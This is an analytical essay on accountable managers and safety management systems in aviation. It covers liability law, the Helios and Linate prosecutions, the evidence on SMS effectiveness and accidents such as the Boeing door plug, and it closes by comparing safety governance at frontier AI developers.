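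EU law leaves each member state to set its own penalties for breaking aviation rules, as long as they are effective, proportionate and dissuasive. A manager could therefore face a personal fine in one country and not in another.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority has the same powers over appointments. British law also lets prosecutors charge a director or manager when a company commits an aviation offence with that person's consent or connivance, or through their neglect. The rule covers senior officers generally, so an airline's finance director could face the same charge as its accountable manager.

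Under Part 119 of Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Regulations, the country's regulator, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority, can direct an airline to remove a chief executive who isn't properly managing the matters they are accountable for.

The Australian power is more useful than the European one when an otherwise sound airline has a bad manager. To replace one person, a European authority may have to threaten the airline's permission to fly, and inspectors will understandably hesitate to ground a fleet for that. But removing a manager achieves little if the manager wasn't the cause of the problem. If Tarn Air's parent company still vetoed any spending above €250,000, a new chief executive would soon face the same limit.

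### What the FAA said about personal liability

The FAA said in its 2023 airport rule that it does not hold an airport's accountable manager personally liable to the agency. Commenters had asked it to state clearly that the manager would face neither certificate action nor a civil penalty, and that the rule was not intended to create or increase personal liability. One commenter wanted accountable managers to be able to seek compensation from tenants, such as airlines that lease part of the airport, for SMS failures in the tenants' areas.

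The FAA called the worry about liability for tenants' actions "misplaced". It had always treated a breach of the airport rules as the certificate holder's breach, and it saw no reason for an SMS to change that. The agency does not intend managers who act within their powers to be personally liable to third parties, but it warned that state law typically decides whether they are. It also declined to add a provision on compensation.

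An American airport director therefore needn't expect an FAA fine just because the airport's SMS fails. But this assurance doesn't stop an injured passenger from suing the director, and it presumably wouldn't protect a director who had personally falsified a record.

The FAA made no similar promise when it discussed enforcement in its 2015 airline rule, and that discussion is about the airline. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, the Aircraft Electronics Association and a training company asked how the agency would treat violations that airlines found through their own SMS. The FAA replied that every SMS would be different, so it would judge compliance on the facts of each case and decide at its discretion whether to take enforcement action. It encouraged airlines to report apparent violations through its voluntary disclosure programme.

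The FAA has less control over lawsuits. Federal law stops it from releasing certain SMS data that companies submit voluntarily, but the agency warned in its 2015 rule that a court may still order an airline to hand over SMS documents in a civil case. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, had opposed further protection because it could make evidence harder to obtain. Most airports belong to public bodies that may also have to release records under state freedom of information laws, which the FAA said it couldn't override without a mandate from Congress.

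An SMS therefore produces the documents that a claimant's lawyer would most want. At Tarn Air, the chief executive's one-word response to the de-icing risk, "Noted", would look bad in court, though the approval of €600,000 for pilot training would look much better. Good records protect a manager who made reasonable decisions, which is probably the best answer to anyone reluctant to keep them.

### The Helios prosecutions

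On 14 August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 took off from Larnaca in Cyprus with its cabin pressure control set to manual. The pilots didn't notice, the cabin failed to pressurise properly, and nearly everyone on board lost consciousness. The aircraft flew to Athens on autopilot, ran out of fuel and crashed, killing all 121 people. Cyprus and Greece both prosecuted the airline's managers, with different results.

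The defendants in Cyprus were executive chairman Andreas Drakos, managing director Demetris Pantazis, operations director George Kikides, chief pilot Ianko Stoimenov and the airline itself. Each faced 238 counts of manslaughter and reckless endangerment, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Helios defendants acquitted*. That was two counts for each victim apart from the pilots. The prosecution argued that the pilots were unfit to fly and that Helios knew or should have known this.

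In December 2011, a majority of the three judges acquitted all the defendants because they found no causal link between them and the deaths. Cyprus's Supreme Court later ordered a retrial, as the Associated Press reported in *Cyprus court orders retrial regarding plane crash*. Six of its nine judges criticised the lower court's "selective and piecemeal" evaluation of the evidence. They also rejected the lower court's view that the defendants could not be criminally liable for how the airline operated overall.

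In April 2012, a Greek court convicted the executives Pantazis, Kikides and Stoimenov and the engineer Alan Irwin of negligent manslaughter and sentenced each to ten years. The court found that the three executives had let an unfit crew fly, according to Greek Reporter. All four remained free on bail while they appealed.

In February 2013, an Athens appeal court acquitted Irwin but convicted the other three of manslaughter with conscious negligence, a misdemeanour. According to the Cyprus Mail's *Sixteenth anniversary of Helios air disaster* (2021), the court let them each pay about €73,000 instead of serving their sentences, and all three did. The Cypriot court then dismissed the remaining charges. The travel blog TravelUpdate later relayed unofficial reports that Greece's Supreme Court had confirmed the three convictions.

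It is unclear whether any defendant was the accountable manager. At Helios the chief executive held that role, but the Associated Press names Drakos as chief executive, while Politis' *Helios, 21 Years Later* names Pantazis. Neither source calls either man the accountable manager.

Accounts also differ on what the accountable manager knew. He told investigators that nobody had ever informed him of a problem that might degrade safety at the company. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority, he had received warnings about the airline's standards and its lack of operational management control in November 2003, March 2004 and July 2004. In a negligence case, a dated warning can matter more than a job title because it helps show what the manager should have acted on.

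### The Linate prosecutions

The other major case is the runway collision at Milan's Linate airport on 8 October 2001. In fog, a business jet took the wrong taxiway and crossed the runway as a Scandinavian Airlines jet was taking off. The collision killed 118 people, including four on the ground. The airport had no working ground radar, which could have shown the controller where the business jet was.

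Italian prosecutors charged 11 people. They included staff of ENAV, the air traffic agency, and of ENAC, the civil aviation regulator. The outcomes for five of them changed the apparent balance of blame:

| Defendant | Post | First verdict | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paolo Zacchetti | Air traffic controller on duty | 8 years | 3 years, which he did not have to serve |
| Vincenzo Fusco | Director of Linate airport for ENAC | 8 years | Acquitted |
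| Francesco Federico | ENAC official responsible for Milan's airports | 6½ years | Acquitted |
| Sandro Gualano | Former chief executive of ENAV | 6½ years | 6½ years |
| Fabio Marzocca | Former director general of ENAV | 4 years 4 months | 4 years 4 months |

The controller, Zacchetti, fared worse than the chief executive in the first verdicts. His sentence was more than twice what the prosecutor had requested, according to FlightGlobal's *Anger at jail terms for controllers and managers found guilty of negligence*. His lawyers argued that if ground radar was essential, the court couldn't convict him for managing badly without it. The international federation of controllers' associations condemned the sentences.

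The Milan appeal court largely reversed that order in July 2006. A lawyer for one of the plaintiffs quotes its reasons at length in Comitato 8 Ottobre's *Information on the Status of the Ordinary Trial*. The judges called the controller the "last and, therefore, weakest link" in the safety chain. His mistake had taken a few seconds, whereas Gualano and Marzocca had neglected for a long time to replace the radar. The judges still upheld the controller's conviction because they considered his failure to stop the business jet a glaring blunder.

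The judges acquitted Fusco and Federico partly because neither had any power over ENAV's managers, who were responsible for installing the equipment. Italy's highest criminal court upheld five convictions in February 2008, including those of Gualano, Marzocca and Zacchetti, according to the Associated Press's *Convictions Stand in Milan Airport Crash* (2008). Three other ENAV staff had already accepted plea bargains, so eight of the 11 defendants were convicted.

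The appeal court's reasoning is close to the theory behind the accountable manager, which is that whoever controls the money and equipment should bear the blame. But the judges applied ordinary criminal law. The collision happened more than four years before ICAO required airlines to have an SMS, and the convictions did not depend on anyone's formal appointment as accountable manager.

More recent Italian cases outside aviation show that a chief executive can go to prison over a safety failure without aviation's rules on accountable managers. In July 2026, a court sentenced Giovanni Castellucci, former chief executive of the motorway operator Autostrade per l'Italia, to 12 years over the 2018 collapse of Genoa's Morandi Bridge. The Law Society of Ireland's *Motorway chief jailed for fatal bridge collapse* (2026) reports 43 deaths and 57 defendants. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that Italy's highest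 court had also made final a five-year sentence for Mauro Moretti, the former head of the state railway, over a 2009 train disaster that killed 32 people.

### Whether just culture protects managers

A just culture tolerates honest errors but not gross negligence or wilful violations. Regulation 376/2014, the EU's law on occurrence reporting, applies this idea to "front-line operators or other persons" whose actions and decisions were commensurate with their experience and training. "Other persons" is broad enough to include a chief executive.

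In practice it helps managers less than pilots or mechanics, because much of the legal protection concerns reports of specific events. A pilot who lands too far down the runway can report it that evening, but a chief executive who gradually cuts the training budget may never have an event to report. Managers also have more time to think and more people to consult, so they have a harder time presenting a bad decision as an honest slip. The Milan judges drew a similar distinction between errors made in seconds and prolonged neglect.

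An airline's just culture policy cannot bind a prosecutor. The EU regulation limits proceedings over unintentional breaches that a state learns about only through the reporting system, but it leaves national criminal law in force. If Tarn Air's chief executive made a reasonable decision that turned out badly, just culture would be a good argument against dismissal but a much weaker defence at a manslaughter trial.

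### The argument over punishment

One argument for penalizing managers personally is that shareholders bear most of the cost when an authority fines an airline. A chief executive whose bonus depends on this year's profit can gain by postponing a safety expense, and may have left by the time the delay causes an accident. A personal penalty makes postponing the expense less attractive.

British banking offers some evidence on whether holding managers personally accountable improves behaviour. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in 2016, regulators approve senior bankers before they start, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. A regulator can fine a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over the bank's botched move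 to a new IT system. When the same regulator evaluated the regime in 2020, most of the senior managers it surveyed thought it had improved behaviour, which is encouraging, although bankers are not impartial when answering their own regulator's survey.

The banking regime also differs from the aviation prosecutions in ways that probably make it a better deterrent. It can penalise a manager for a failure that kills nobody, while manslaughter charges require a death. Fatal accidents are so rare that whether an accountable manager ever has one depends partly on luck. The courts are also slow. The Athens appeal ruling came seven and a half years after the Helios crash, and the airline had closed about a year after the crash. The convictions were therefore too late to change how Helios was run, though they may have frightened executives elsewhere.

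One objection to punishment is that it discourages reporting. The best-known evidence comes from Denmark, which changed its law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers could report incidents without fear of punishment. Reports rose from fewer than 20 a year to several hundred. This is strong evidence for protecting the controllers who file reports, but it doesn't show that threatening the chief executive with punishment would discourage reporting.

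Threatening the chief executive creates a different risk, because a manager who expects every written warning to be used as evidence may prefer to hear bad news by phone, or not at all. Part 5 partly guards against this by requiring the accountable manager to review safety performance regularly, so not knowing about a problem could itself be a sign of neglect. Authorities and courts could reinforce this duty by treating a manager who ignored a warning more severely than one who received it and made a defensible choice.

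Personal liability may also put off good candidates. The comments on the FAA's airport rule show that airports worry about it, though not that anyone has turned down the post. Some refusals would be useful, because a candidate who declines when the parent company won't hand over control of the budget has found the flaw that the authority should be looking for.

The Helios case supports the scapegoating objection more strongly. According to Politis, an unpublished Cypriot inquiry identified 12 people as responsible, seven of them civil aviation officials involved in licensing and supervising the airline. None of the seven was tried. Helios's chief operating officer, who had joined two weeks before the crash, told investigators that the airline had no formal budgets and that its accountable managers did not control decisions about resources. If he was right, accountable managers could be blamed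 for decisions they had no power to make. The Linate acquittals suggest that courts can recognise this problem, but Fusco and Federico spent more than two years with convictions before they were cleared.

Personal consequences are justified if they depend on what the manager controlled, knew and did, rather than on how many people died. Authorities should be able to fine or remove an accountable manager for neglect found in a routine audit, and prosecutors should reserve prison for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. By that standard, Tarn Air's chief executive deserves a harsher penalty for ignoring the de-icing risk than for failing to fill two mechanics' jobs, even if no crash results.

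## How well safety management systems work, and how they fail

Penalising a manager for neglecting an SMS is justified only if an SMS makes flying safer. Regulators have plausible reasons to think it does but little direct evidence, and several serious accidents have involved companies that already had one.

### The FAA's cost and benefit estimates

For its 2015 airline rule, the FAA reviewed US airline accidents from fiscal years 2001 to 2010 and identified 123 with causes that an SMS could have mitigated, down from 172 in an earlier count. It then estimated how much airlines might save from 2014 to 2023 by avoiding deaths, injuries, aircraft damage, investigations and employee compensation claims. The figures below are in millions of 2010 dollars, discounted at 7% a year. The last row is the difference between the first two.

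| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 104.9 | 241.9 |
| Costs of setting up and running an SMS | 135.1 | 135.1 |
| Net benefit | −30.2 | +106.8 |

The FAA concluded that the benefits justified the costs, but its range of estimates includes a net loss. The low and high figures come from different examples of what airlines might do about the hazards they find. The agency didn't estimate how likely a loss is.

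A more serious flaw is that the FAA didn't estimate the cost of fixing the problems an SMS finds, even though it counted preventing accidents through those fixes as a possible benefit. At Tarn Air, that would mean counting the benefit of fewer unstable approaches but not the €600,000 cost of the pilot training.

If the fixes cost more than $106.8 million, even the high estimate becomes a loss. That is about $1.2 million over ten years for each of the 90 airlines the FAA expected to cover, and a large airline could easily spend that much on one modification to its fleet. Phoenix Air Group, a charter company, told the FAA in a later consultation that its own fixes had ranged from free to hundreds of thousands of dollars per aircraft.

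The 123 accidents are also weaker evidence than they seem, because an analyst who already knows why an aircraft crashed can usually think of a process that would have caught the problem. It is much harder to judge whether a real airline would have noticed the problem in time and then paid to fix it.

The best economic argument for the rule is that preventing one crash could pay for it. The FAA valued a life at $8.9 million, so the rule's undiscounted cost of $224.3 million equals the value of about 25 lives. The crash of Colgan Air flight 3407 near Buffalo in 2009 killed 50 people. But when the benefit could depend on a single crash, the estimate is almost impossible to check afterwards. Airlines might go ten years without such a crash for reasons unrelated to an SMS, or have one despite it.

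The Aircraft Electronics Association objected that small airlines have too few incidents for an SMS to be worth the money. The FAA expected a small carrier with nine or fewer aircraft to spend an average of $164,500 a year in the first three years. It replied that Congress had ordered the rule, and that the cost was below 2% of revenue at the small businesses with published figures. The revenue comparison shows that most small airlines can afford an SMS, but not that they benefit from one.

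The FAA didn't put a dollar value on the benefits of the 2024 rule. It estimated costs of $47.4 million a year, or $194.5 million over five years at a 7% discount rate, again not counting the fixes. Charter and commuter operators' share of this averages roughly $19,000 a year per operator.

From 2015 to 2019, charter and commuter operators had 215 accidents, which killed 121 people, and air tour operators had 33, which killed 16. The FAA judged that an SMS could have mitigated 35 of the charter and commuter accidents and four of the air tour accidents, all of which involved deaths or serious injuries. It also included 11 accidents related to design or manufacturing. The FAA called the probability of mitigation "uncertain", which is more candid than the 2015 analysis.

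Several commenters on the 2024 rule asked for studies showing that an SMS reduces accidents. The FAA acknowledged "the lack of studies documenting reduced accident rates under SMS". It relied instead on the logic of finding hazards early and on anecdotes from companies in its voluntary programme. One company credited its SMS with getting formal management action on high-risk problems within hours and on low-risk ones in less than 90 days. An accountable manager is supposed to make this kind of response possible. But companies that volunteer for a safety programme probably care more about safety than the rest, so their results may not be typical.

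### What the studies found

The most useful review is *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012), published by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates transport accidents. Matthew Thomas searched seven databases for peer-reviewed studies in English that measured a safety outcome, and kept 37 of the 2,009 articles he found. Of these, 23 concerned ordinary workplace injuries and 14 rare disasters such as refinery explosions and air crashes.

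Only three of the 37 were about aviation, and none of them compared accident rates at airlines with and without an SMS. One linked types of maintenance error to their causes, one used a survey to work out which parts of an airline's SMS most influenced the others, and one examined employees' attitudes to unsafe acts.

Thomas graded the studies with a scale that Australian health researchers use for medical treatments. Only one was a randomised trial, which covered 15 manufacturing sites and didn't measure whether accidents fell. Another 17 compared groups of organisations at the same time, and 16 measured outcomes at a single point, mostly through surveys. In many of the surveys, the same people rated both their company's safety system and its safety. A cheerful employee might rate both highly, creating a correlation that had little to do with the system.

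The results for workplace injuries are fairly encouraging. Two studies, one of paint factories in Taiwan and one of chemical plants, found significantly lower accident rates at companies with certified systems. Thomas does not report how large the differences were. Companies that seek certification may also have been safer to begin with.

Results for rare disasters are much weaker. Only four of the studies in this group used objective measures. In one, European researchers found that a standard audit of safety management at hazardous industrial sites could not predict injuries or leaks, though it had some success predicting self-reported accident rates. An American study across several industries found only weak evidence that companies with fewer everyday injuries also had fewer catastrophic accidents. An airline may therefore learn little about its risk of a crash from a drop in back sprains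 among baggage handlers.

According to the summary at the front of the review, an SMS does appear to reduce accidents in high-risk industries. The rest of the review is more cautious. The evidence better supports the discussion, where Thomas concedes that even the most recent research could not adequately answer the question.

Thomas also raised the possibility that adding components to an SMS could make it worse. Companies keep adding them and rarely dare to remove any, so each gets less time and money. Nobody knew which components were critical, so nobody could advise a company on which ones it could safely drop.

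Accident statistics don't show how well SMSs work either. IATA (2026) counted one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012–2016. The fatal accident rate fell by about 38% while many countries were introducing SMS rules, but airlines also bought newer aircraft and improved their training in those years. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the fall is due to SMSs.

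The same objection applies to *The Relationship Between the Improvement of the Safety Management System*, which uses 40 years of accident data to link a sharp fall in accident rates to ICAO's *Safety Management Manual*. The study dates the manual to December 2010, but ICAO had already published a second edition in 2009. Even with the right date, the manual's publication doesn't mean that airlines had started to follow it.

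More recent work is mostly about how companies use their systems. *A scientific examination of fleet air international's management system* (Savenkovs and Ērgle, 2025) examines one airline's audits, changes and internal event reports from January 2025. A month of reports can show what the airline's staff are reporting, but not how it compares with other airlines. *An Integrated Framework for Implementing Safety-I and Safety-II Principles in Aviation Safety* (No and Cha, 2025) argues that companies still use their SMS mainly to react to failures. If that is right, many companies are missing the main benefit that regulators claim for an SMS.

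The ATSB has since begun the *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems*, after several of its investigations found significant problems with how air transport operators used their SMSs. The study was still under way in June 2026. It should show which problems are common, but a study of deficiencies won't measure how many accidents a good SMS prevents.

### Whether the accountable manager makes a difference

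None of the results that Thomas discusses separates the effect of the accountable manager from that of the rest of the SMS. The closest factor studied was "management commitment", which several studies associated with safer behaviour. One study of offshore oil and gas companies in the UK also associated it with lower accident rates. But a survey by researchers in Taiwan found that it had no direct effect, and pointed instead to supervision, reporting and teamwork.

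Commitment also doesn't give a manager control. Tarn Air's chief executive was committed to hiring four mechanics, but the parent company could veto the hires. The airline would have scored well for commitment in a survey while its accountable manager lacked the money to act.

The effect of having an accountable manager is hard to isolate because the rules normally require an airline to introduce the role together with hazard reporting and audits. If accidents then fall, any of these could be responsible. During the consultation on the FAA's 2024 rule, the Small UAV Coalition, which represents drone companies, asked why one person had to meet all four tests when a company might have a finance chief and a head of personnel who know their areas better. The agency referred it to guidance on designating the person and, as in 2015, offered no evidence that one person works better than several.

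The case for a single accountable manager therefore still rests on argument and individual accidents, and regulators don't have the evidence to quantify the effect of having one.

### Boeing's SMS and the door plug

Boeing adopted an SMS voluntarily, and the FAA accepted it before the 2024 rule made one compulsory for large manufacturers. Boeing was therefore ahead of most of its industry. In October 2023, only 30 design and manufacturing companies were in the FAA's voluntary programme, and five of them had an accepted SMS.

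Congress ordered an outside review of Boeing's safety culture in the same December 2020 law that required the new rule. The expert panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and interviewed more than 250 people. It published 27 findings and 53 recommendations in February 2024.

The panel found that Boeing's written procedures followed the ICAO and FAA frameworks, but employees were often unsure what the SMS required of them, and some doubted that it would last. Boeing's several channels for reporting problems confused people who wanted to use them. The panel also described a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff over safety culture.

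Boeing had reorganised the supervision of employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf, to protect them from pressure. One finding was that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and furlough rankings.

In EASA's terms, Boeing's SMS was present but not fully operating. The panel based its conclusions mostly on evidence it gathered before the accident that drew public attention to them.

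On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 soon after it left Portland, Oregon. Several people had minor injuries, but nobody died. The panel, called a door plug, was missing the four bolts that should have stopped it from moving. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened it so that a supplier's staff could repair damaged rivets nearby. Nobody recorded the removal, so nothing prompted an inspector to check that the bolts had gone back in.

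The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in June 2025 that Boeing had failed to give factory workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow its process for removing parts. It also blamed the FAA, whose surveillance had failed to make Boeing correct repeated and systemic failures in that process. The board considered Boeing's voluntary SMS inadequate before the accident because it had not identified and reduced such risks in advance.

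The repeated failures are the strongest evidence against Boeing's SMS. An unrecorded removal of a part is an accident precursor, much like an unstable approach at an airline. Boeing could have counted these removals, set an alert level and reported the trend to the executives who controlled the factory's staffing and training, even if no one foresaw that a door plug would come off in flight.

The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), a report by a committee of experts, concludes that the accident also involved a loss of critical knowledge between the supplier and Boeing. It argues that a manufacturer that outsources parts and labour keeps the safety risk that comes with them. The regulator therefore can't just inspect the two companies separately, because someone also has to check how they work together.

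Several things changed after the accident:

- The FAA stopped Boeing from making more than 38 of its 737 MAX aircraft a month, and raised the limit to 42 in October 2025.
- Boeing gave the FAA an improvement plan in May 2024, with more training, simpler work instructions and tighter control of unfinished work.
- In December 2025, Boeing completed its purchase of most of Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier that built the fuselage.
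- The 2024 rule requires existing manufacturers that it covers to have a compliant SMS by late May 2027.

Buying the supplier is probably the change most relevant to an accountable manager, because it puts more of the factory work under the same management, though it doesn't ensure that those managers will listen. The production limit is a good incentive, since Boeing earns more when the FAA is satisfied, but the FAA's decision to raise the limit is only indirect evidence that the SMS has improved. Better evidence would be a sustained fall in unrecorded removals, more reports from factory workers, and proof that managers acted on those reports.

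Neither the expert panel's main findings nor the NTSB's conclusions depended on whether Boeing had named an accountable manager. The company's senior executives had plenty of money and authority, but they had not used either in response to an important pattern in the factory.

### Manx2 flight 7100

Boeing's executives had power but lacked the right information. Before Manx2 flight 7100 crashed, the company that held the certificate had too little control over the flights it was legally responsible for.

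On 10 February 2011, a small turboprop from Belfast tried to land at Cork in fog. The crew abandoned two approaches. On the third, they descended below the minimum height allowed without sight of the runway. They lost control while trying to abandon that approach, and the aircraft hit the ground. Six of the 12 people on board died, including both pilots.

The passengers had bought their tickets from Manx2, an Isle of Man company that had no air operator certificate. Flightline, a Spanish airline based in Barcelona, held the certificate, and a third company had supplied the aircraft. Passengers could reasonably have believed that Manx2 was their airline, but Flightline, which they had probably never heard of, was legally responsible for the flight.

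In its 2014 final report, the Irish Air Accident Investigation Unit attributed the crash to a loss of control during the attempted climb. The contributing factors it listed included the crew's tiredness, inadequate training for the captain's promotion, and the pairing of the two pilots. It also found that neither Flightline nor the Spanish authority had adequately supervised an operation so far from the airline's base.

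The investigators recommended that the European Commission restrict ticket sellers from exercising operational control over the airlines that fly for them. They saw a danger that the ticket seller, which had the customers and the money, would run the operation while the airline held the certificate.

European rules already required Flightline to have an accountable manager with the corporate authority to ensure that its operations were financed and carried out to the required standard. They did not yet require the full SMS that European airlines later had to adopt, so the case is better evidence about the accountable manager than about the SMS. Having an accountable manager in Barcelona did not ensure that Flightline controlled who flew together from Belfast or whether they were rested.

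An inspector could have tested this with a question from the audit of Tarn Air: who can cancel a flight, and who has actually done so? If the answer is usually the ticket seller, the accountable manager lacks practical control, regardless of what is written on the certificate. The inspector would also have had to visit where the aircraft fly, because an audit at head office might have found everything in order.

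### Why the systems fail

These accidents fall into four groups by cause. A company can have more than one problem, so the table lists the cause each accident best illustrates.

| Cause | Example | What failed | Sign an inspector could look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real control | Manx2 flight 7100 | The certificate holder did not adequately supervise a distant operation | Another company decides who flies and when |
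| Information never reached the top | Broome Aviation in Australia | Pilots felt pressure not to record defects | Mechanics find defects that pilots never wrote down |
| Paper compliance | The Calabasas helicopter crash | The operator had an SMS but did not evaluate whether it worked | No completed checks of risk controls |
| Weak oversight | Boeing's process for removing parts | The FAA did not make Boeing fix repeated failures | The same finding returns year after year |

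**No real control** is the failure that the accountable manager's post most directly addresses. Contracting out work makes it more likely. The National Academies give the older example of ValuJet flight 592, which crashed in Florida in 1996. A maintenance contractor had sent the airline 144 expired oxygen generators without the proper safety caps, and with labels that led ValuJet's workers to think they were empty. The generators started an intense fire in the hold. Investigators blamed the contractor first, and then ValuJet for failing to oversee it. The accountable manager of an airline that contracts out maintenance needs a budget and the power to inspect contractors and stop using them.

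An accountable manager who has every power in the regulations can still fail if information about problems doesn't reach them. At Broome Aviation, current and former pilots told the ATSB about pressure not to report defects on maintenance documents, according to Australian Aviation's *ATSB criticises CASA over Cessna highway crash*. Pilots also experienced or saw pressure from management to fly aircraft they considered unsafe. A confidential reporting system may help when a middle manager is hiding problems from the chief executive. It is much less useful when the chief executive is the source of the pressure, and pilots then need a way to report to the aviation authority.

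**Paper compliance** is easiest to see in the January 2020 crash at Calabasas, California, where a charter helicopter hit a hillside, killing all nine people on board. The operator had an SMS, but it had no documented policy and no safety assurance evaluations (NTSB, 2024). The NTSB recommended that the operator join the FAA's voluntary programme, but the operator chose not to.

**Weak oversight** lets the other three problems continue. An Australian government audit of 2010–11, ANAO's *Implementation and Administration of the Civil Aviation Safety Authority's Safety Management System*, noted that the regulator had set no date for assessing whether an airline's approved SMS could work as intended, so an airline could have an approved system for some time before anyone outside the company checked it. The National Academies warned in 2024 that the FAA might already be struggling to regulate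 every part of the US aviation system, and that it needed enough staff with the right expertise.

Another kind of failure doesn't fit these groups. In January 2023, two sightseeing helicopters collided on Australia's Gold Coast, killing four people. The operator had followed a change management process before it reopened a landing pad. But the process didn't cover the effect on its existing scenic flights, as ATSB investigator Peter Ayre explains in *Approach to SMS in AO-2023-001* (2025), and nobody formally examined where the flight paths crossed.

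The accountable manager in such a case may have control, honest staff and a working process but never hear about the hazard because the analysis left it out, and more authority wouldn't help. A better remedy is to have pilots who use both flight paths review the change before it takes effect, and to require the analyst to draw the paths on the same map.

### The defenders' reply, and how to test it

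Defenders of SMS say that in cases like these, companies implemented it badly. One witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that two companies can have the same system on paper, and that how well each one works depends on the maturity of the company's safety culture (testimony published by openparliament.ca). On this view, the Calabasas crash is a reason to require a complete SMS and inspect it. The NTSB drew that conclusion, and argued that low participation in the voluntary programmes showed that a mandate was needed.

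A second defence of SMSs doesn't rely on accident statistics. Thomas compares parts of an SMS to a parachute, which nobody has tested in a randomised trial. A company that wants to stop an accident from happening again has to find out why it happened, and it would be silly to suspend investigations until someone had completed such a trial.

This is a good argument for investigating accidents but a weaker one for the other measures. A parachute has a large and immediate effect, while a safety review board, or having one accountable manager instead of two, could easily have a small one that might depend on the company.

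The argument that SMS failures come from poor implementation is right in many cases, but it can become impossible to disprove. If a company with an SMS avoids accidents, the SMS gets the credit, but if the company has an accident, investigators find a weakness in its SMS and conclude that it never had a proper one. The FAA lists Calabasas among the accidents that an SMS could have prevented, although the operator had some form of SMS. It would be fairer to judge a rule by what ordinary companies do when they have to follow it, including those that do the minimum.

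Inspectors would therefore have to grade operators before any accidents happen, then compare their accident records several years later. The defenders would be right if operators with good grades had clearly fewer accidents than similar operators with poor ones. If the two groups did equally well, either an SMS has little effect or inspectors can't recognise a good one.

Researchers could also test whether SMS works by studying the roughly 1,800 American charter and commuter operators that have to adopt one by May 2027, since some will finish years before others. The keenest companies probably adopt early, so researchers could compare how much early and late adopters improved over the same period rather than how safe they are.

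Accident counts alone probably won't show whether SMS works. If all 35 charter and commuter accidents that the FAA called mitigable were prevented, and the amount of flying stayed the same, the five-year total would fall from 215 to 180. The difference between two totals of this size typically varies by about 20 through chance alone, so a fall of 35 would narrowly miss the usual standard for statistical significance. A real SMS would prevent fewer than 35, which would be even harder to detect.

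Researchers should therefore also measure how long a company takes to act on a warning, which could separate the accountable manager's effect from that of the rest of the SMS. They could collect serious hazard reports from airlines that all have an SMS but whose accountable managers have different spending powers, and count the days from each report to a funded decision. Tarn Air would be a useful case because its parent company changed the chief executive's powers while the rest of its SMS stayed the same. If airlines like this fixed serious hazards no faster after such a change, the argument for giving one person control of the money would be much weaker.

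## Who answers for safety at AI developers today

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, don't need a certificate to operate, and they don't need a regulator to accept their managers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each publish a safety framework, a set of rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from their own models. As of the end of 2026, none of the four appears to have publicly named one person who controls the company's money and staff and also answers for safety.

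### Anthropic

Anthropic has the clearest safety post of the four. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, commits the company to having a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for implementing the policy. The company has made this commitment since the first version of the policy in 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The RSO's duties include approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviewing major contracts and receiving reports that the company has broken its own rules.

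Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts draft a report on the risks of its models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. If the policy is read literally, the RSO has a veto, which is more power than an airline's safety manager has. But two people also answer for one decision, and the policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree.

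Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company that elects some of its directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Both must approve the report in advance if the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. This exception is sensible because any company in a race could make that argument. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review and approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy.

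The policy is weaker on resources. The RSO oversees its implementation, "including the allocation of sufficient resources", but the policy doesn't give the RSO a budget or the power to hire. An RSO who thought the testing team was too small could object to a release, but might have to ask someone else for more staff.

The policy doesn't name the RSO either. Anthropic gave the post to co-founder Jared Kaplan in October 2024, when it made the changes described in *Anthropic Updates Its Responsible Scaling Policy With New Danger Thresholds*. It is not clear whether he still held the post at the end of 2026.

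Anthropic has some checks on the RSO. Employees can take a suspected breach to an executive who doesn't report to the RSO, and a complaint about the RSO must go to at least one director. An outside reviewer also checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. That review excludes "substantive outcomes", so in EASA's terms it could show that the system is operating but not that it is effective.

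### OpenAI

OpenAI divides the work between advisers, a decision-maker and a board committee. Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, and "OpenAI Leadership" can approve or reject the recommendation. An appendix defines "OpenAI Leadership" as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, and makes that person responsible for resourcing the framework. The decision therefore belongs to Sam Altman, the chief executive, unless he has delegated it.

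The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair that year and Altman left it, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. The chief executive therefore no longer sits on the committee that reviews his decisions. The framework didn't identify the members of the Safety Advisory Group, according to the same article.

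A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of 28 May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Its section on responsibility for risk management names no individuals. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the Californian law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's directors oversee risk for EU purposes. This arrangement would not meet ICAO's definition of an accountable manager, which requires a single, identifiable person.

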